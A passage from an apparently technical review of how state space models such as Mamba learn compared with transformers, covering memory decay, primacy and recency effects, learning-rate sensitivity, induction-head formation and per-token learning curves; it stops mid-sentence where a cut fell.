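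An SSM layer normally starts with an empty state, h_0 = 0. By step t, it has multiplied token j's contribution by every decay factor from A_(j+1) to A_t, as shown in the unrolled recurrence. In Mamba, each number in the state has its own factor between 0 and 1. The table shows how much of a token remains if the factor stays constant.

| Decay factor | After 10 tokens | After 100 tokens | After 200 tokens |
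|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 82% |

Mamba computes the decay factor as exp(−Δa), where a is a learned positive number and Δ is a step size that depends on the current token. If a is 1, a step size of 0.05 gives a factor of 0.95, and 0.001 gives 0.999. The step size also scales the current token's contribution to the state, so when the state decays slowly, the current token tends to add little to it.

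*Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proved that a token's influence on a later output, meaning how much the output changes when the token changes slightly, shrinks at least exponentially with distance. The theorem covers Mamba and many related models, but the guaranteed rate depends on the largest decay factor in the layer. If that factor is 0.999, the theorem allows a token to keep most of its influence over 200 steps.

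In practice, influence fell exponentially with distance in Mamba models of several sizes, both before and throughout training. The preference for recent tokens therefore can't come only from the training text, and it can be severe. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained models to classify small images presented as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Replacing the last 32 pixels with noise cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, while replacing the first 32 left it at 66%.

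### Why recent tokens give an early training signal

Decay weakens the training signal from distant tokens as well as their trace in the state. Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, derived this for a network whose training they could reduce to an input weight a, a recurrent weight b and an output weight c. For a sequence of T inputs, the input weight changes in proportion to

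`Σ c b^(T−i) (s_i − c b^(T−i) a)  (over all i ≤ T)`

where s_i is the strength of the correlation between input i and the correct answer. The factor b^(T−i) is the decay from the forward pass. If b is 0.95, an input 100 steps before the end contributes only 0.6% as much signal as an equally informative final input. The network therefore learns correlations with late inputs faster. The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs and weights that are already aligned with the data, so its numbers don't carry over directly to Mamba.

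The recurrent weight, which controls how long the memory lasts, receives a signal with a different factor, (T−i) b^(T−i−1). For b = 0.95, this factor is 1 for an input one step back, 7.5 at 20 steps, 0.6 at 100 steps and less than 0.01 at 200. Inputs about 20 steps back therefore influence the length of the memory most. If b rises to 0.99, the peak moves to about 100 steps. This suggests one way learning could spread gradually from the end towards the middle, as each extension of the memory makes more distant tokens useful for training.

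Recent tokens may also help an SSM to leave the plateau early. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, showed that each decay factor a in a simple SSM changes during training according to

`da/dt = bc (γ_0 + γ_1 a + γ_2 a² + …)`

Here b and c are the corresponding write and read weights. The coefficient γ_0 depends on the second-to-last input, γ_1 on the input before that, and so on. If a starts near zero, its powers are tiny and only γ_0 matters. When the second-to-last inputs are small, γ_0 is also small, and the decay factors change slowly at first, then quickly once they cross a threshold. This pattern disappears when those inputs are large, because γ_0 is then generally not negligible.

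So an SSM can have its own plateau and transition if the task depends only on distant inputs. In position retrieval, the target is a recent token as often as a distant one, so some of the training signal is easy to use from the start. But the analysis assumes decay factors near zero, whereas practical SSMs often start with much longer memories.

### Why the first tokens survive

The pretrained Mamba model in *Shaking Up VLMs* learned the end of the sequence first, then the beginning, and then the middle. Decay alone doesn't explain this order, because it would make an SSM learn the beginning last.

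Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, 2025) looked for the cause in two trained language models, Falcon Mamba 7B and Mamba 1.4B. They gave the models lists of 8 to 128 short statements such as "Mike likes Sara", followed by the start of one, such as "Mike likes". Recall was best for statements at the beginning and end of the list, so accuracy plotted against position formed a U. The dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb.

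When Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the query, recall fell at all positions, but especially for the most recent statements. This would be expected if decay causes the advantage at the end of the list.

To explain the advantage at the beginning, they looked for channels with a long memory. A channel is one dimension of the layer's input, with its own small state. They multiplied each state entry's decay factors from the second token to the end of the list, and selected the channels in which more than 70% of entries had a product of at least 0.7. Over 100 tokens, a product of 0.7 requires an average factor of about 0.996. Falcon Mamba had few of these channels, and they were concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17.

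Airlangga and colleagues then took the three layers with the most of these channels and set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first statement. Recall of that statement dropped sharply, but doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. In Mamba 1.4B, they had to intervene in more layers to get a strong effect, perhaps because the smaller model spreads its long memory more widely.

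The experiment shows that recall of the first statement depends on these channels, but it doesn't explain why the first statement is recalled better than those in the middle, since a channel with a factor of 0.999 preserves token 100 better than token 1. Another experiment suggests that the empty starting state matters. When Airlangga and colleagues filled the state of layer 31 with random numbers between 0 and 1 before the first token, recall improved mainly in the middle, which flattened the U.

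Early positions could be easy to identify because the state starts empty. After the first token, the state contains only that token, and the second token changes it a lot. By token 100, the state is a mixture of many tokens, and one more changes it little. Later layers could therefore distinguish position 1 from position 2 much more easily than position 100 from position 101. This would help with position retrieval in particular. It is a conjecture, however, and the experiment on layer 31 tested recall of names rather than positions.

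All of these results come from models that had finished training, so they show where Mamba stores early tokens but not the order in which it learned to retrieve them. The link to the learning curves is an inference, plausible because the empty state and the decay are present from the first training step. Testing it would require repeating the interventions on checkpoints from a position-retrieval run.

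Early tokens can lose their advantage in long documents. Wang, Cai and colleagues hid a false statement in long documents and asked Mamba-Codestral-7B, a language model built on Mamba, to retrieve it. Accuracy was high when the statement was near the end of the document and lower when it was near the beginning. The difference in length may explain why Falcon Mamba behaved differently, since even a decay factor of 0.999 per step leaves only 0.7% of a token's contribution after 5,000 steps.

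*Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (Morita, 2025) reports the opposite pattern in S4, an older SSM whose decay does not depend on the input. Morita trained a single layer of S4 to detect whether a number had appeared in a list of 64, 128 or 256 numbers. The model was most accurate on the first numbers and showed no advantage for the last ones. Its accuracy was lowest for recent numbers when it was tested immediately after the list.

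Morita also found that step sizes below about 0.03 became dominant during training, and that longer lists led to smaller ones. The model failed to learn when the step sizes were frozen. Small steps preserve distant inputs but make neighbouring ones harder to tell apart, although Morita leaves open why the model did worst on recent numbers. Mamba solved even the hardest version of the task perfectly, so the comparison could not include it. Still, the result shows that SSMs do not always favour both ends of a sequence.

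### Neighbouring positions on a spiral

To find the cause of slow learning, Pantazopoulos and colleagues examined the embeddings of the 200 position tokens, the vectors that represent the possible answers. At every quarter of training, they projected these vectors onto a plane. In Mamba2, the vectors formed a spiral on which neighbouring positions lay side by side. This arrangement appeared first among the tokens for the beginning and end of the sequence, where accuracy also improved first.

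The hybrids gradually lost the spiral shape, but neighbouring positions stayed close together. Transformers developed no such order, with or without rotary encoding. The task doesn't directly reward this order, because the loss treats the answers as unrelated symbols. If the correct position is 58, the loss is the same whether the model puts a probability of 10% on 57 or on 3.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that this arrangement may slow learning. This could happen if the model also uses these vectors to score its answers. Two unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, while two with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are only 0.14 apart. To prefer one answer over its neighbour by the same margin, the model needs a signal ten times as strong along the line between the two closer vectors.

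But the evidence is correlational, and the transformer without position encoding is a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. It had no spiral, yet it needed about 12 million examples, as many as the hybrids. So a model can learn this task slowly even when neighbouring positions don't have similar embeddings. Similar embeddings also don't prevent a model from solving the task, since the hybrids had them and still solved it.

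The spiral could also be a result of the SSM's difficulty in telling nearby positions apart, rather than its cause. If the SSM's state is almost the same for a token at position 57 as for one at position 58, training pushes the two answer vectors in similar directions. A direct test would be to train Mamba2 with the position embeddings fixed at random, well-separated values. If it still learned slowly and from the ends inward, the spiral would not be the cause.

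### What the initial memory makes learnable

In *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason why early memory matters. For each delay, they measure how well a weighted sum of the numbers in the state can reconstruct the input from that many steps ago. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for none, and the scores for all delays add up to at most the size of the state. An SSM with 32 numbers in its state could remember 32 inputs perfectly, or 200 inputs with an average score of 0.16.

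Guan and colleagues showed that these scores also determine what information the gradient contains. If the correct answer depends on an input whose score is zero, the weight update contains no information about that dependence, so the model can't start learning it. Because even a small nonzero score is enough for learning to start, they conclude that an SSM should begin with the longest possible memory, even if this reduces accuracy.

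Guan and colleagues tested S4D, a simplified version of S4, on six tasks with long inputs. Models that started with a short memory extended it during training, but on the task for which the researchers plotted this change, it remained shorter than the memory the better-designed models had before training. When the starting values were well designed, keeping the decay factors fixed often worked better than training them. The best run with fixed factors beat the best run with trained ones on four of the six tasks. On a document-matching task, the best fixed run reached 90.6% and the best trained run reached 86.3%.

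This theory fits the early success at the end of the sequence, where the initial memory is strongest, but it does not predict an advantage at the beginning. It also covers only models with constant decay, whereas Mamba can keep one token and discard the next.

A model whose state has many different decay rates can learn distant tokens from much less data. According to *Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning* (Livi, 2026), the data needed to detect a dependence grows exponentially with distance if the training signal fades exponentially. If the signal fades by a factor of 0.95 per step and the noise is well-behaved, going from 100 to 200 steps multiplies the required data by more than 28,000. If the signal instead fades in proportion to 1/distance, the same change multiplies it by four.

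A broad mixture of fast and slow decay rates can produce this gentler fading, but whether a network acquires one depends on training as well as architecture. In Livi's experiments, the fading stayed exponential in a network with frozen gates, while a network with a trainable gate for each neuron developed a broad range of time scales. Livi tested older gated recurrent networks, so how far the result applies to Mamba is still an open question. Falcon Mamba does have long-memory channels, so slow rates can at least exist alongside fast ones.

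### Many steep steps or a slow rise everywhere?

As the earlier averaging example showed, a slow mean can hide a sudden improvement at each position. Theory gives no reason to assume that an SSM must learn each position slowly. Smékal, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a theory of learning dynamics in deep state space models*, analysed a linear one-layer SSM with a fixed decay factor and equal read and write weights. The product Λ of these two weights follows

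`dΛ/dt = 2Λ(σ − ηΛ)/τ`

where σ measures how strongly the faded input correlates with the correct answer, η measures the strength of the faded input itself, and τ sets the speed of training. While Λ is small, it grows slowly because its growth rate is proportional to Λ. It then rises quickly and levels off at σ/η, which gives an S-shaped curve. Starting from a thousandth of its final value, Λ needs 4.7 units of time to reach 10% and another 4.4 to reach 90%, if one unit is τ/2σ.

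The same equation describes feedforward networks with two linear layers. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that deep linear networks can learn in rapid stages, starting with the strongest correlations. A single-layer network learns almost everything at the same time, and learns fastest at the start. An SSM layer behaves like the deeper network because its write and read weights multiply each other, as the attention and the output weight do in the toy model of attention.

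The equation also suggests that the steps in the learning curve become more gradual with distance. Suppose the inputs are random and the correct answer is the input from a fixed number of positions back. The correlation σ then shrinks with distance in the same way as the token's trace. With a decay factor of 0.95, the unit of time τ/2σ is about 100 times longer for a token 100 positions back than for one 10 positions back. The more distant token therefore has a much longer plateau, and its rise takes about 100 times as long.

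On a linear training axis, the learning curves of an SSM of this kind would rise early and steeply for recent positions, and later and more gradually for distant ones. On a logarithmic axis, the rises would look more alike. The average would then rise slowly both because the model learns positions at different times and because it learns the distant ones gradually. However, this calculation treats each distance as a separate task, while a real model learns all positions together and can change its decay factors.

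The published per-position plots can't settle the question, because they show accuracy, which can make gradual learning look sudden. They do show that the positions improve at different times in one Mamba2 model. Suppose the model narrows a token's location to 64 possible positions, then halves that number with every million examples. The loss on the position token falls steadily, by 0.69 per million examples, but accuracy takes 4 million examples to rise from 1.6% to 25% and only 2 million more to reach 100%.

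The spiral makes this kind of gradual narrowing plausible, since a model that places neighbouring answers together may learn a token's approximate position before its exact one. Plotting the loss for each position, or the average distance between the predicted and correct positions, would show this narrowing if the checkpoints were close enough together.

### Transformers can lose the middle too

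Trained transformers can also recall the middle of a long text worst, a pattern called "lost in the middle". In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) argues that the architecture creates a tendency towards this pattern before any training. In an untrained transformer, attention at each position takes a roughly equal average of that token and all earlier ones. The first token contributes to the average at every position, while token 100 contributes only from position 100 onwards, and each further layer compounds the difference. The last token has a separate advantage because residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry it directly to the model's final output.

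Chowdhury calculates that the influence of the middle of the sequence is on the order of 1/(H−1)! in a transformer with H layers. With 12 layers, as in the position-retrieval experiment, that is about one forty-millionth. Yet the transformer in that experiment learned all 200 positions at almost the same time. A strong bias at the start of training therefore need not determine the order of learning, so the SSM's initial decay alone may not explain the order in which it learns positions.

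The training data can produce the same pattern. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) reports that models favoured the beginning when trained on tasks requiring long-term retrieval, favoured the end when trained on tasks weighted towards recent information, and showed the U-shape when trained on both together. Position retrieval queries all positions equally often, so this cause is absent there. Ordinary text probably requires both kinds of retrieval, so it is hard to attribute a U-shaped recall curve in a fully trained language model to its architecture.

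## How far the contrast depends on task, depth and tuning

The learning rate, the shape of the network and the task can all change how a transformer compares with an SSM. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained more than 3,000 models, using about 20,000 GPU-hours, on multi-query associative recall and on copying a string. They concluded that the two architectures differ mainly in how easily training finds a solution, and less in what they can compute.

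### A narrow band of learning rates

For the recall task, Okpekpe and Orvieto generated 100,000 training sequences at each of four lengths, from 64 tokens with 4 key-value pairs to 512 tokens with 64 pairs. They varied the models' width, the number of entries in each token's vector, from 64 to 2,048. They trained every configuration at a range of learning rates and with three random seeds.

Two-layer attention models solved the task at every width and across a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, a long-convolution model often grouped with SSMs, scored near zero at most learning rates and did well at only a few. Earlier experiments by other researchers had used a coarser grid of learning rates and suggested that a recurrent model needs to be about as wide as the sequence is long. With a finer grid, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width. On the copying task,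 Mamba also succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates, while a transformer with rotary encoding succeeded across a wide one.

The result of a comparison can therefore depend on which learning rates the researchers try. For position retrieval, Pantazopoulos and colleagues tried 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001. If Mamba's usable range on that task ran from 0.00002 to 0.00004, or began above 0.0001, they would have missed it. The same gaps would matter much less for a transformer.

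Changing the learning rate also stretches or compresses a learning curve. Under gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small training steps, dividing the learning rate by five makes every stage take five times as many steps. The transition then looks a fifth as steep on a linear step axis but equally steep on a logarithmic one. If two architectures do best at different learning rates, those rates may explain part of the difference in steepness between their curves.

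### Wide or deep

The shape of an SSM can matter as much as its learning rate. On the copying task, Okpekpe and Orvieto compared three Mamba models with a transformer:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rotary encoding | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba, deeper | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
| Mamba, wider | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

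Doubling the depth of the smallest Mamba helped only a little, while making it 37.5% wider was enough to solve the task. Larger total memory is unlikely to be the reason, because the wide model's layer widths add up to only 12 × 1,408 = 16,896, compared with 24,576 for the deep one. If both models keep the same amount of state per unit of width, the wide one has about 31% less state in total but more in each layer.

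The SSMs in the position-retrieval experiment had 24 layers of width 1,024, which is the less successful shape. Pantazopoulos and colleagues chose it to match the transformer's parameter count and width, a reasonable way to make the comparison fair. But a shallower, wider Mamba could also have matched the parameter count, and might have passed 95% accuracy within the 20 million examples.

This is only a possibility, because copying a whole string and reporting one token's position are different tasks. The same 24-layer models also solved n-gram retrieval with the same three learning rates, so the set-up does not prevent retrieval in general. Quadrupling the state size in each layer did not get any SSM to 95% on position retrieval, which suggests that any benefit of extra width would not come from a larger state alone.

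The SSMs' early start at the two ends of the sequence is harder to attribute to shape or tuning. A poor learning rate would probably delay learning or stop it, yet the SSMs rose above chance about 5 million examples before the transformer. The larger, pretrained Mamba in *Shaking Up VLMs* also learned the ends before the middle, in a different training set-up. The slow spread towards the middle could more easily be a result of shape or tuning. A wider or better-tuned Mamba might still begin at the ends but then learn the middle quickly, in which case its average accuracy would rise much more steeply.

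The comparison with hybrids has a similar weakness. All the hybrids had a width of 1,024 but only 8 to 16 SSM layers instead of 24, so more frequent attention usually meant fewer SSM layers. In the copying experiment, however, a 12-layer Mamba of that width did even worse than a 24-layer one, so having fewer SSM layers is unlikely to explain the hybrids' success.

A direct test would repeat the position task with 12 layers of width 1,408 and a finer grid of learning rates, and plot accuracy by position. If the wider model also learned the positions at the ends first, that would be stronger evidence that the order of learning comes from Mamba rather than from this configuration.

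### What one-layer models learn

Transformers and SSMs also respond differently to depth on the recall task. One-layer attention models failed at every width up to 2,048. Two-layer attention models solved the task even at the smallest width, and further layers brought no improvement. Recurrent models improved with width at both depths, and Mamba could solve the task with a single layer.

Okpekpe and Orvieto plotted learning curves for one-layer Hyena, Mamba and attention models on sequences of 256 tokens with 16 pairs. For Hyena and Mamba, they used the smallest width that solved the task, and for attention they used the largest width they had tried.

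| One-layer model | Width | Course of the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyena | 1,024 | Falls smoothly | Rises steadily until the task is solved |
| Mamba | 64 | Sharp bump | Rises until the task is solved |
| Attention | 2,048 | Sharp bump | Barely changes |

A bump here is a sudden change in an otherwise steady loss curve, like the one Olsson and colleagues observed when induction heads formed. Mamba's accuracy resembles Hyena's, but its loss resembles that of attention, which we wouldn't expect if transformers always learned suddenly and SSMs always learned smoothly. The attention model also shows that the loss can change suddenly without the model having solved its task.

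The evidence about Mamba is less clear than the table suggests. Okpekpe and Orvieto report a "significant loss bump" in their text, but their caption for the same plot describes both Mamba and Hyena as learning smoothly. The Mamba model was also only a sixteenth as wide as the Hyena model, so the difference may not come from the architecture alone. The attention result does not depend on how one reads the Mamba curve.

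Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that during its bump, the one-layer transformer attempts to form an induction head but cannot use it, because the circuit needs two layers. Their results would also fit a partial solution, in which the model learns only that the answer is one of the 16 values in the sequence and guesses among them. Its loss would then be ln 16, or 2.77, compared with ln 8,192, or 9.01, for guessing from the whole vocabulary. It would get one of 16 queries right on average. With 4 or 64 pairs, it would also average one correct answer per sequence if it were asked for every pair. One-layer transformers did recall about one pair on average at every sequence length. Plotting how much probability the model gives to the values in the sequence, before and after the bump, would test this explanation.

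### Convolutions and DeltaNet

One-layer attention can solve the task with the addition of a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of its neighbours. When Okpekpe and Orvieto added one before the step that computes the queries, keys and values, accuracy rose from 2% to 99%. A convolution on the keys alone or the values alone worked equally well, but one on the queries alone left accuracy at 2%.

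A convolution on the keys can replace the first half of an induction head, because it puts information about the previous token into each key vector. The model then needs to learn one attention pattern instead of two that depend on each other. The theories of attention learning would predict a shorter plateau in such a model, but Okpekpe and Orvieto report only its final accuracy.

Mamba contains a short convolution too, but removing it lowered the one-layer model's accuracy only from 99% to 98%. Removing the gate that multiplies the layer's output had the same small effect, and so did placing Mamba's recurrence in a transformer-style block. The recurrence is evidently enough for recall. Adding position encodings made practically no difference to Mamba.

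None of these changes addresses the narrow band of learning rates. Mamba2 was slightly more tolerant than Mamba, but only DeltaNet, another recurrent model, came close to a transformer. DeltaNet updates its state differently. When a token with key vector k arrives, the model multiplies the old state by

`A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ`

where I is the identity matrix, k_t has length 1 and β_t determines how much to erase. The update shrinks only what the state holds in the direction of k_t. Everything at right angles to it stays intact, however many tokens follow. In Mamba, by contrast, a token's contribution fades with every later token, whether or not the two have anything to do with each other.

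Okpekpe and Orvieto suggest that training is more stable in DeltaNet because the learning signal from distant tokens does not necessarily fade. They did not isolate this cause, and the available software limited their DeltaNet models to a width of 256. Still, the result shows that not every recurrent model needs a learning rate within a narrow band. The Gated DeltaNet layers in Ai2's recent hybrids combine DeltaNet's update with a decay, so they may not tolerate as wide a range of learning rates.

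### One transformer, gradual and abrupt

The variety of the training data can determine whether a transformer changes gradually or abruptly, even when the architecture and task are fixed. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between a fixed set of states, ten in this experiment, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The researchers drew K different chains before training and took all training sequences from them.

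A model can predict the next state in two broad ways. It can estimate the probabilities from the input sequence, which works for any chain, or it can identify which of the K training chains produced the sequence and use that chain's memorised probabilities. Either method can rely on how often each state occurs or on which states follow which.

Suppose the sequence so far is A B A B A C A. A appears four times out of seven, so a model that relies on counts of single states predicts A with a probability of 57%. Counting transitions gives a better prediction. A was followed by B twice and by C once, so the probabilities are 67% for B and 33% for C.

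To find out which strategy a model used at each point in training, Gibson and colleagues compared its predictions with those of an ideal version of each strategy. Almost all models began by counting single states. Their later development depended on K:

| Number of training chains | What follows the counting of single states |
|---|---|
| Small | The model identifies the chain from single states, then gradually shifts to using transitions |
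| Intermediate | The model abruptly starts counting transitions, then drifts towards memorised chains |
| Large | The model abruptly starts counting transitions and keeps doing so |

The abrupt change appears as a steep drop in the training loss, so it does not come from an all-or-nothing metric. It coincides with the formation of an induction head. The memorising strategy uses a different circuit, in which the second attention layer averages over the sequence instead of searching it for the current state. A gradual change in the predictions can involve a sharper change inside the model. The first layer's attention to the preceding state rose sharply when models began to use transitions, whether or not they were memorising.

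Gibson and colleagues attribute the boundary between small and intermediate K to which circuit forms first. Above this boundary, the induction head takes the same amount of training to form regardless of the number of chains. With fewer chains, the memorising circuit forms before the induction head. The upper boundary apparently reflects how many chains the model can store and tell apart. Just below the upper boundary, models count transitions for a long time before they memorise. Halving the distance to that boundary makes this phase about four times as long.

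Although the experiment did not include an SSM, it undermines any attempt to infer the architecture from the shape of a single curve. A transformer trained on few chains differs from one trained on many in the feature that is supposed to separate transformers from SSMs.

### State tracking, where recurrent models need less data

Associative recall and copying favour a model that can look back at earlier tokens, whereas state tracking favours one that updates a running result. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measures how much data different models need to learn state tracking, mainly on the task of adding a list of numbers modulo m. For the list 2 1 0 3 4 and m = 5, the running totals are 2 3 3 1 0, so the answer is 0.

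They compared a transformer with six layers to two recurrent models with one layer each. One was an LSTM, a recurrent network that dates from 1997. The other was a dense SSM, whose state follows

`h_t = A(x_t) h_(t−1)`

where each input token selects a full matrix A. Such a matrix can rearrange the state or reverse its sign. This is useful for parity, the case m = 2, because a model can store the result as 1 or −1 and reverse the sign whenever the input is 1. Mamba's decay factors can shrink a number in the state but not reverse its sign.

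For each combination of model and task, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched for the smallest training set that let at least one of 15 runs learn the task. The search took more than 200,000 training runs. The table gives the results for parity on sequences of mixed lengths up to 20.

| What the model has to output during training | Transformer | LSTM | Dense SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | Not learned | 64 | 38 |
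| All running totals, after reading the whole input | 744 | 13,400 | Not learned |
| Each running total as soon as its number arrives | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

The recurrent models needed far less data than the transformers when they had to give only the final answer or could report each total immediately. The ranking reversed when the models had to list all the totals afterwards. This partly tests recall, because a recurrent model must either remember all the totals or reconstruct them from its memory of the input. A transformer can look back at the input and the totals it has already written.

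These results do not show whether any of the models learned suddenly, because Ebrahimi and colleagues report the size of the smallest sufficient training set, not performance during training. Each run could last up to 250,000 steps, however small its training set was, so an LSTM that needs only 64 examples might pass over them thousands of times, stay at chance for most of that time and then improve abruptly.

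The results also do not show that SSMs in general are good at state tracking. The researchers included Mamba only in a second test, which measured whether learning one sequence length helps with others. They added up the data that separate models needed for each length and divided the sum by the data that one model needed for all lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that the single model reuses what it learns across lengths.

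The ratio was 0.28 for the transformer that wrote out all its totals after the input, so if the separate models needed 900 examples altogether, a joint model would need about 3,200. The LSTM and the dense SSM had ratios well above 1 when they gave only the final answer or reported each total immediately. In these two formats, Mamba shared slightly more than the transformer but far less than the other recurrent models. It also shared poorly when it listed the totals afterwards.

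### Grokking and other direct comparisons

Grokking, or sudden improvement after memorisation, also occurs outside transformers. In *A short project on Mamba* (2024), Tlaie trained a much simplified Mamba on modular addition. The model first fitted its training data and only later generalised to new sums. The project took about 20 hours of spare time, and the model lacked Mamba's convolution and many stacked blocks, so the result shows little more than that a small gated recurrent model can grok.

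In an appendix to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) discuss grokking in Mamba. They report that performance rose by 0.18 at epoch 132 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), shortly after three features appeared at epochs 125, 128 and 130. They still describe Mamba's learning as "smooth and continuous" and contrast it with several abrupt changes in transformers. This is weak evidence for either side of the contrast, because the reported jump fits poorly with that description and the appendix includes no matching transformer run.

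Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) provide a more useful comparison in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*. They trained models on individual facts about 1,000 invented entities, such as the height of each, and on questions that required comparing several of them. The training questions covered only 900 of the entities. The test used the same kind of question about the other 100, which the models had seen only in individual facts.

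On questions about five entities, a transformer learned to do this, especially if it wrote out the five values before answering. A Mamba model with the same number of parameters answered questions about the 900 familiar entities perfectly, but its accuracy on the other 100 stayed near zero, whether or not it wrote out the values. It showed no early partial success like that seen in position retrieval. The results on learning rates suggest that a finer search is needed before concluding that Mamba cannot learn the task.

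The transformer's rise was not especially sudden either. Pengmei and colleagues fitted its accuracy with an S-shaped curve over the logarithm of the training steps:

`accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x_0)))  with x = log₁₀(steps)`

On questions about which of five entities had the highest value, the fitted accuracy curve for the transformer that wrote out the values had a ceiling L of 92%, a steepness k of 4.67 and a midpoint at 20,000 steps. In this fit, accuracy rose from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling between about 7,000 and 59,000 steps, which is about a quarter of the 200,000-step run.

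## Per-token learning curves in language-model pretraining

Predicting ordinary text takes so many skills that learning any one of them barely changes a language model's average loss. The formation of induction heads is an exception. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, the loss fell visibly faster during a short period than just before or after it, and the curve only flattened during the rest of training.

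### The induction-head transition

This "bump" came between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models. Before it, the loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 lower than on the 50th. Afterwards the gap stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, which corresponds to roughly 1.5 times as much probability on the correct token. Models of very different sizes ended up with about the same gap. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, had no bump and never gained much from the extra context.

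To see what had changed, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens in the opening of a Harry Potter book. The end of the name "Dursleys" became much easier to predict because the name had occurred before. The same new skill raised the loss on "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two interventions suggest that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. The first let each attention head mix a token's key vector with that of the previous token, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then improved in the same way as deeper ones, and deeper models improved earlier. The second removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, which eliminated almost all of the benefit from later context.

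For large models, the evidence linking induction heads to the other improvements is only correlational. Some of the training runs had just 15 checkpoints, and a more general change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both. Later work by Yin and Steinhardt attributes the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt mainly to a different set of heads.

### What determines the timing

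Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads form. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the number of tokens in each sequence, the heads begin to form after about

`N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38`

training tokens. The predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across transformers with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The table gives the formula's predictions for three settings that they tested.

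| Sequences per batch | Tokens per sequence | Training tokens | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 million | 15,600 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 million | 2,800 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 million | 780 |

With larger batches, the transition happens after fewer training steps but more training tokens. Which of two runs with different batch sizes reaches it first can therefore depend on whether the horizontal axis shows steps or tokens.

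The training data affect how steep the transition is. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of training passages that contained a repeated word pair, induction heads began to form at about the same time but developed faster. Induction heads did not form when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter.

The set of attention heads in a model's induction circuit can change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined three transformers that use about a billion parameters per token. Two-thirds of the heads in the final induction circuit could already be identified within the first 0.3 to 2% of training. But the early circuit also contained heads that later took on other roles, and the early and final circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads.

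Xu also tracked attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. In two of the models, they became widespread only after 10 to 20 times as many tokens as the induction circuit had needed. In one of these, OLMo 1B, the share of such heads rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints 147 billion tokens apart, about 5% of the run. Xu calls this a sharp transition, but the rise could have taken all of that interval or only a small part of it. In the other two models, the share rose gradually.

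### Single tokens rise and fall

The induction-head transition affects many tokens at once. To find out when models learn everything else, researchers have to follow each token separately. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) did this for a million tokens that the models had not seen in training. They trained five transformers with 124 million parameters and saved 222 checkpoints of each. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often dropped or rose suddenly, at similar points in all five runs. Frequent tokens were learned earlier, and their loss was less likely to rise again later.

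Chang and colleagues counted a token as learned once its loss had fallen halfway from the chance level to its minimum. This criterion is lenient. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance-level loss is 10.8. If a token's minimum loss is 2.5, the halfway point is 6.7, where the model assigns the correct token a probability of only about 0.1%.

Chang and colleagues fitted the losses for single occurrences of a word with a flexible smooth curve that can rise and fall several times. An S-shaped curve had worked in earlier research for the average loss over all occurrences of a word, but they rejected it for single occurrences because some of those losses had both peaks and dips.

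### From token steps to a smooth average

Wang and colleagues returned to the S-shape in order to explain scaling laws. A scaling law describes how a model's average loss L falls with the amount of training, the amount of data or the size of the model, usually as a power law:

`L(a) = k a^(−α) + E`

Here a is the quantity that varies, E is the loss that remains however large a becomes, and k and α are constants. On a plot of single tokens, Wang and colleagues saw long flat stretches with a drop in between instead of power laws. They described the loss on token i by

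`loss_i(a) = post_i + Δ_i [1 − σ(λ_i (a − τ_i))],  with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))`

The learning time τ is the centre of the drop in loss, the size Δ is how far the loss falls, and post is the level it reaches. The sharpness λ determines how long the drop takes, with the middle 80% taking 4.4/λ.

The slope of this curve shows how fast the model is improving on the token:

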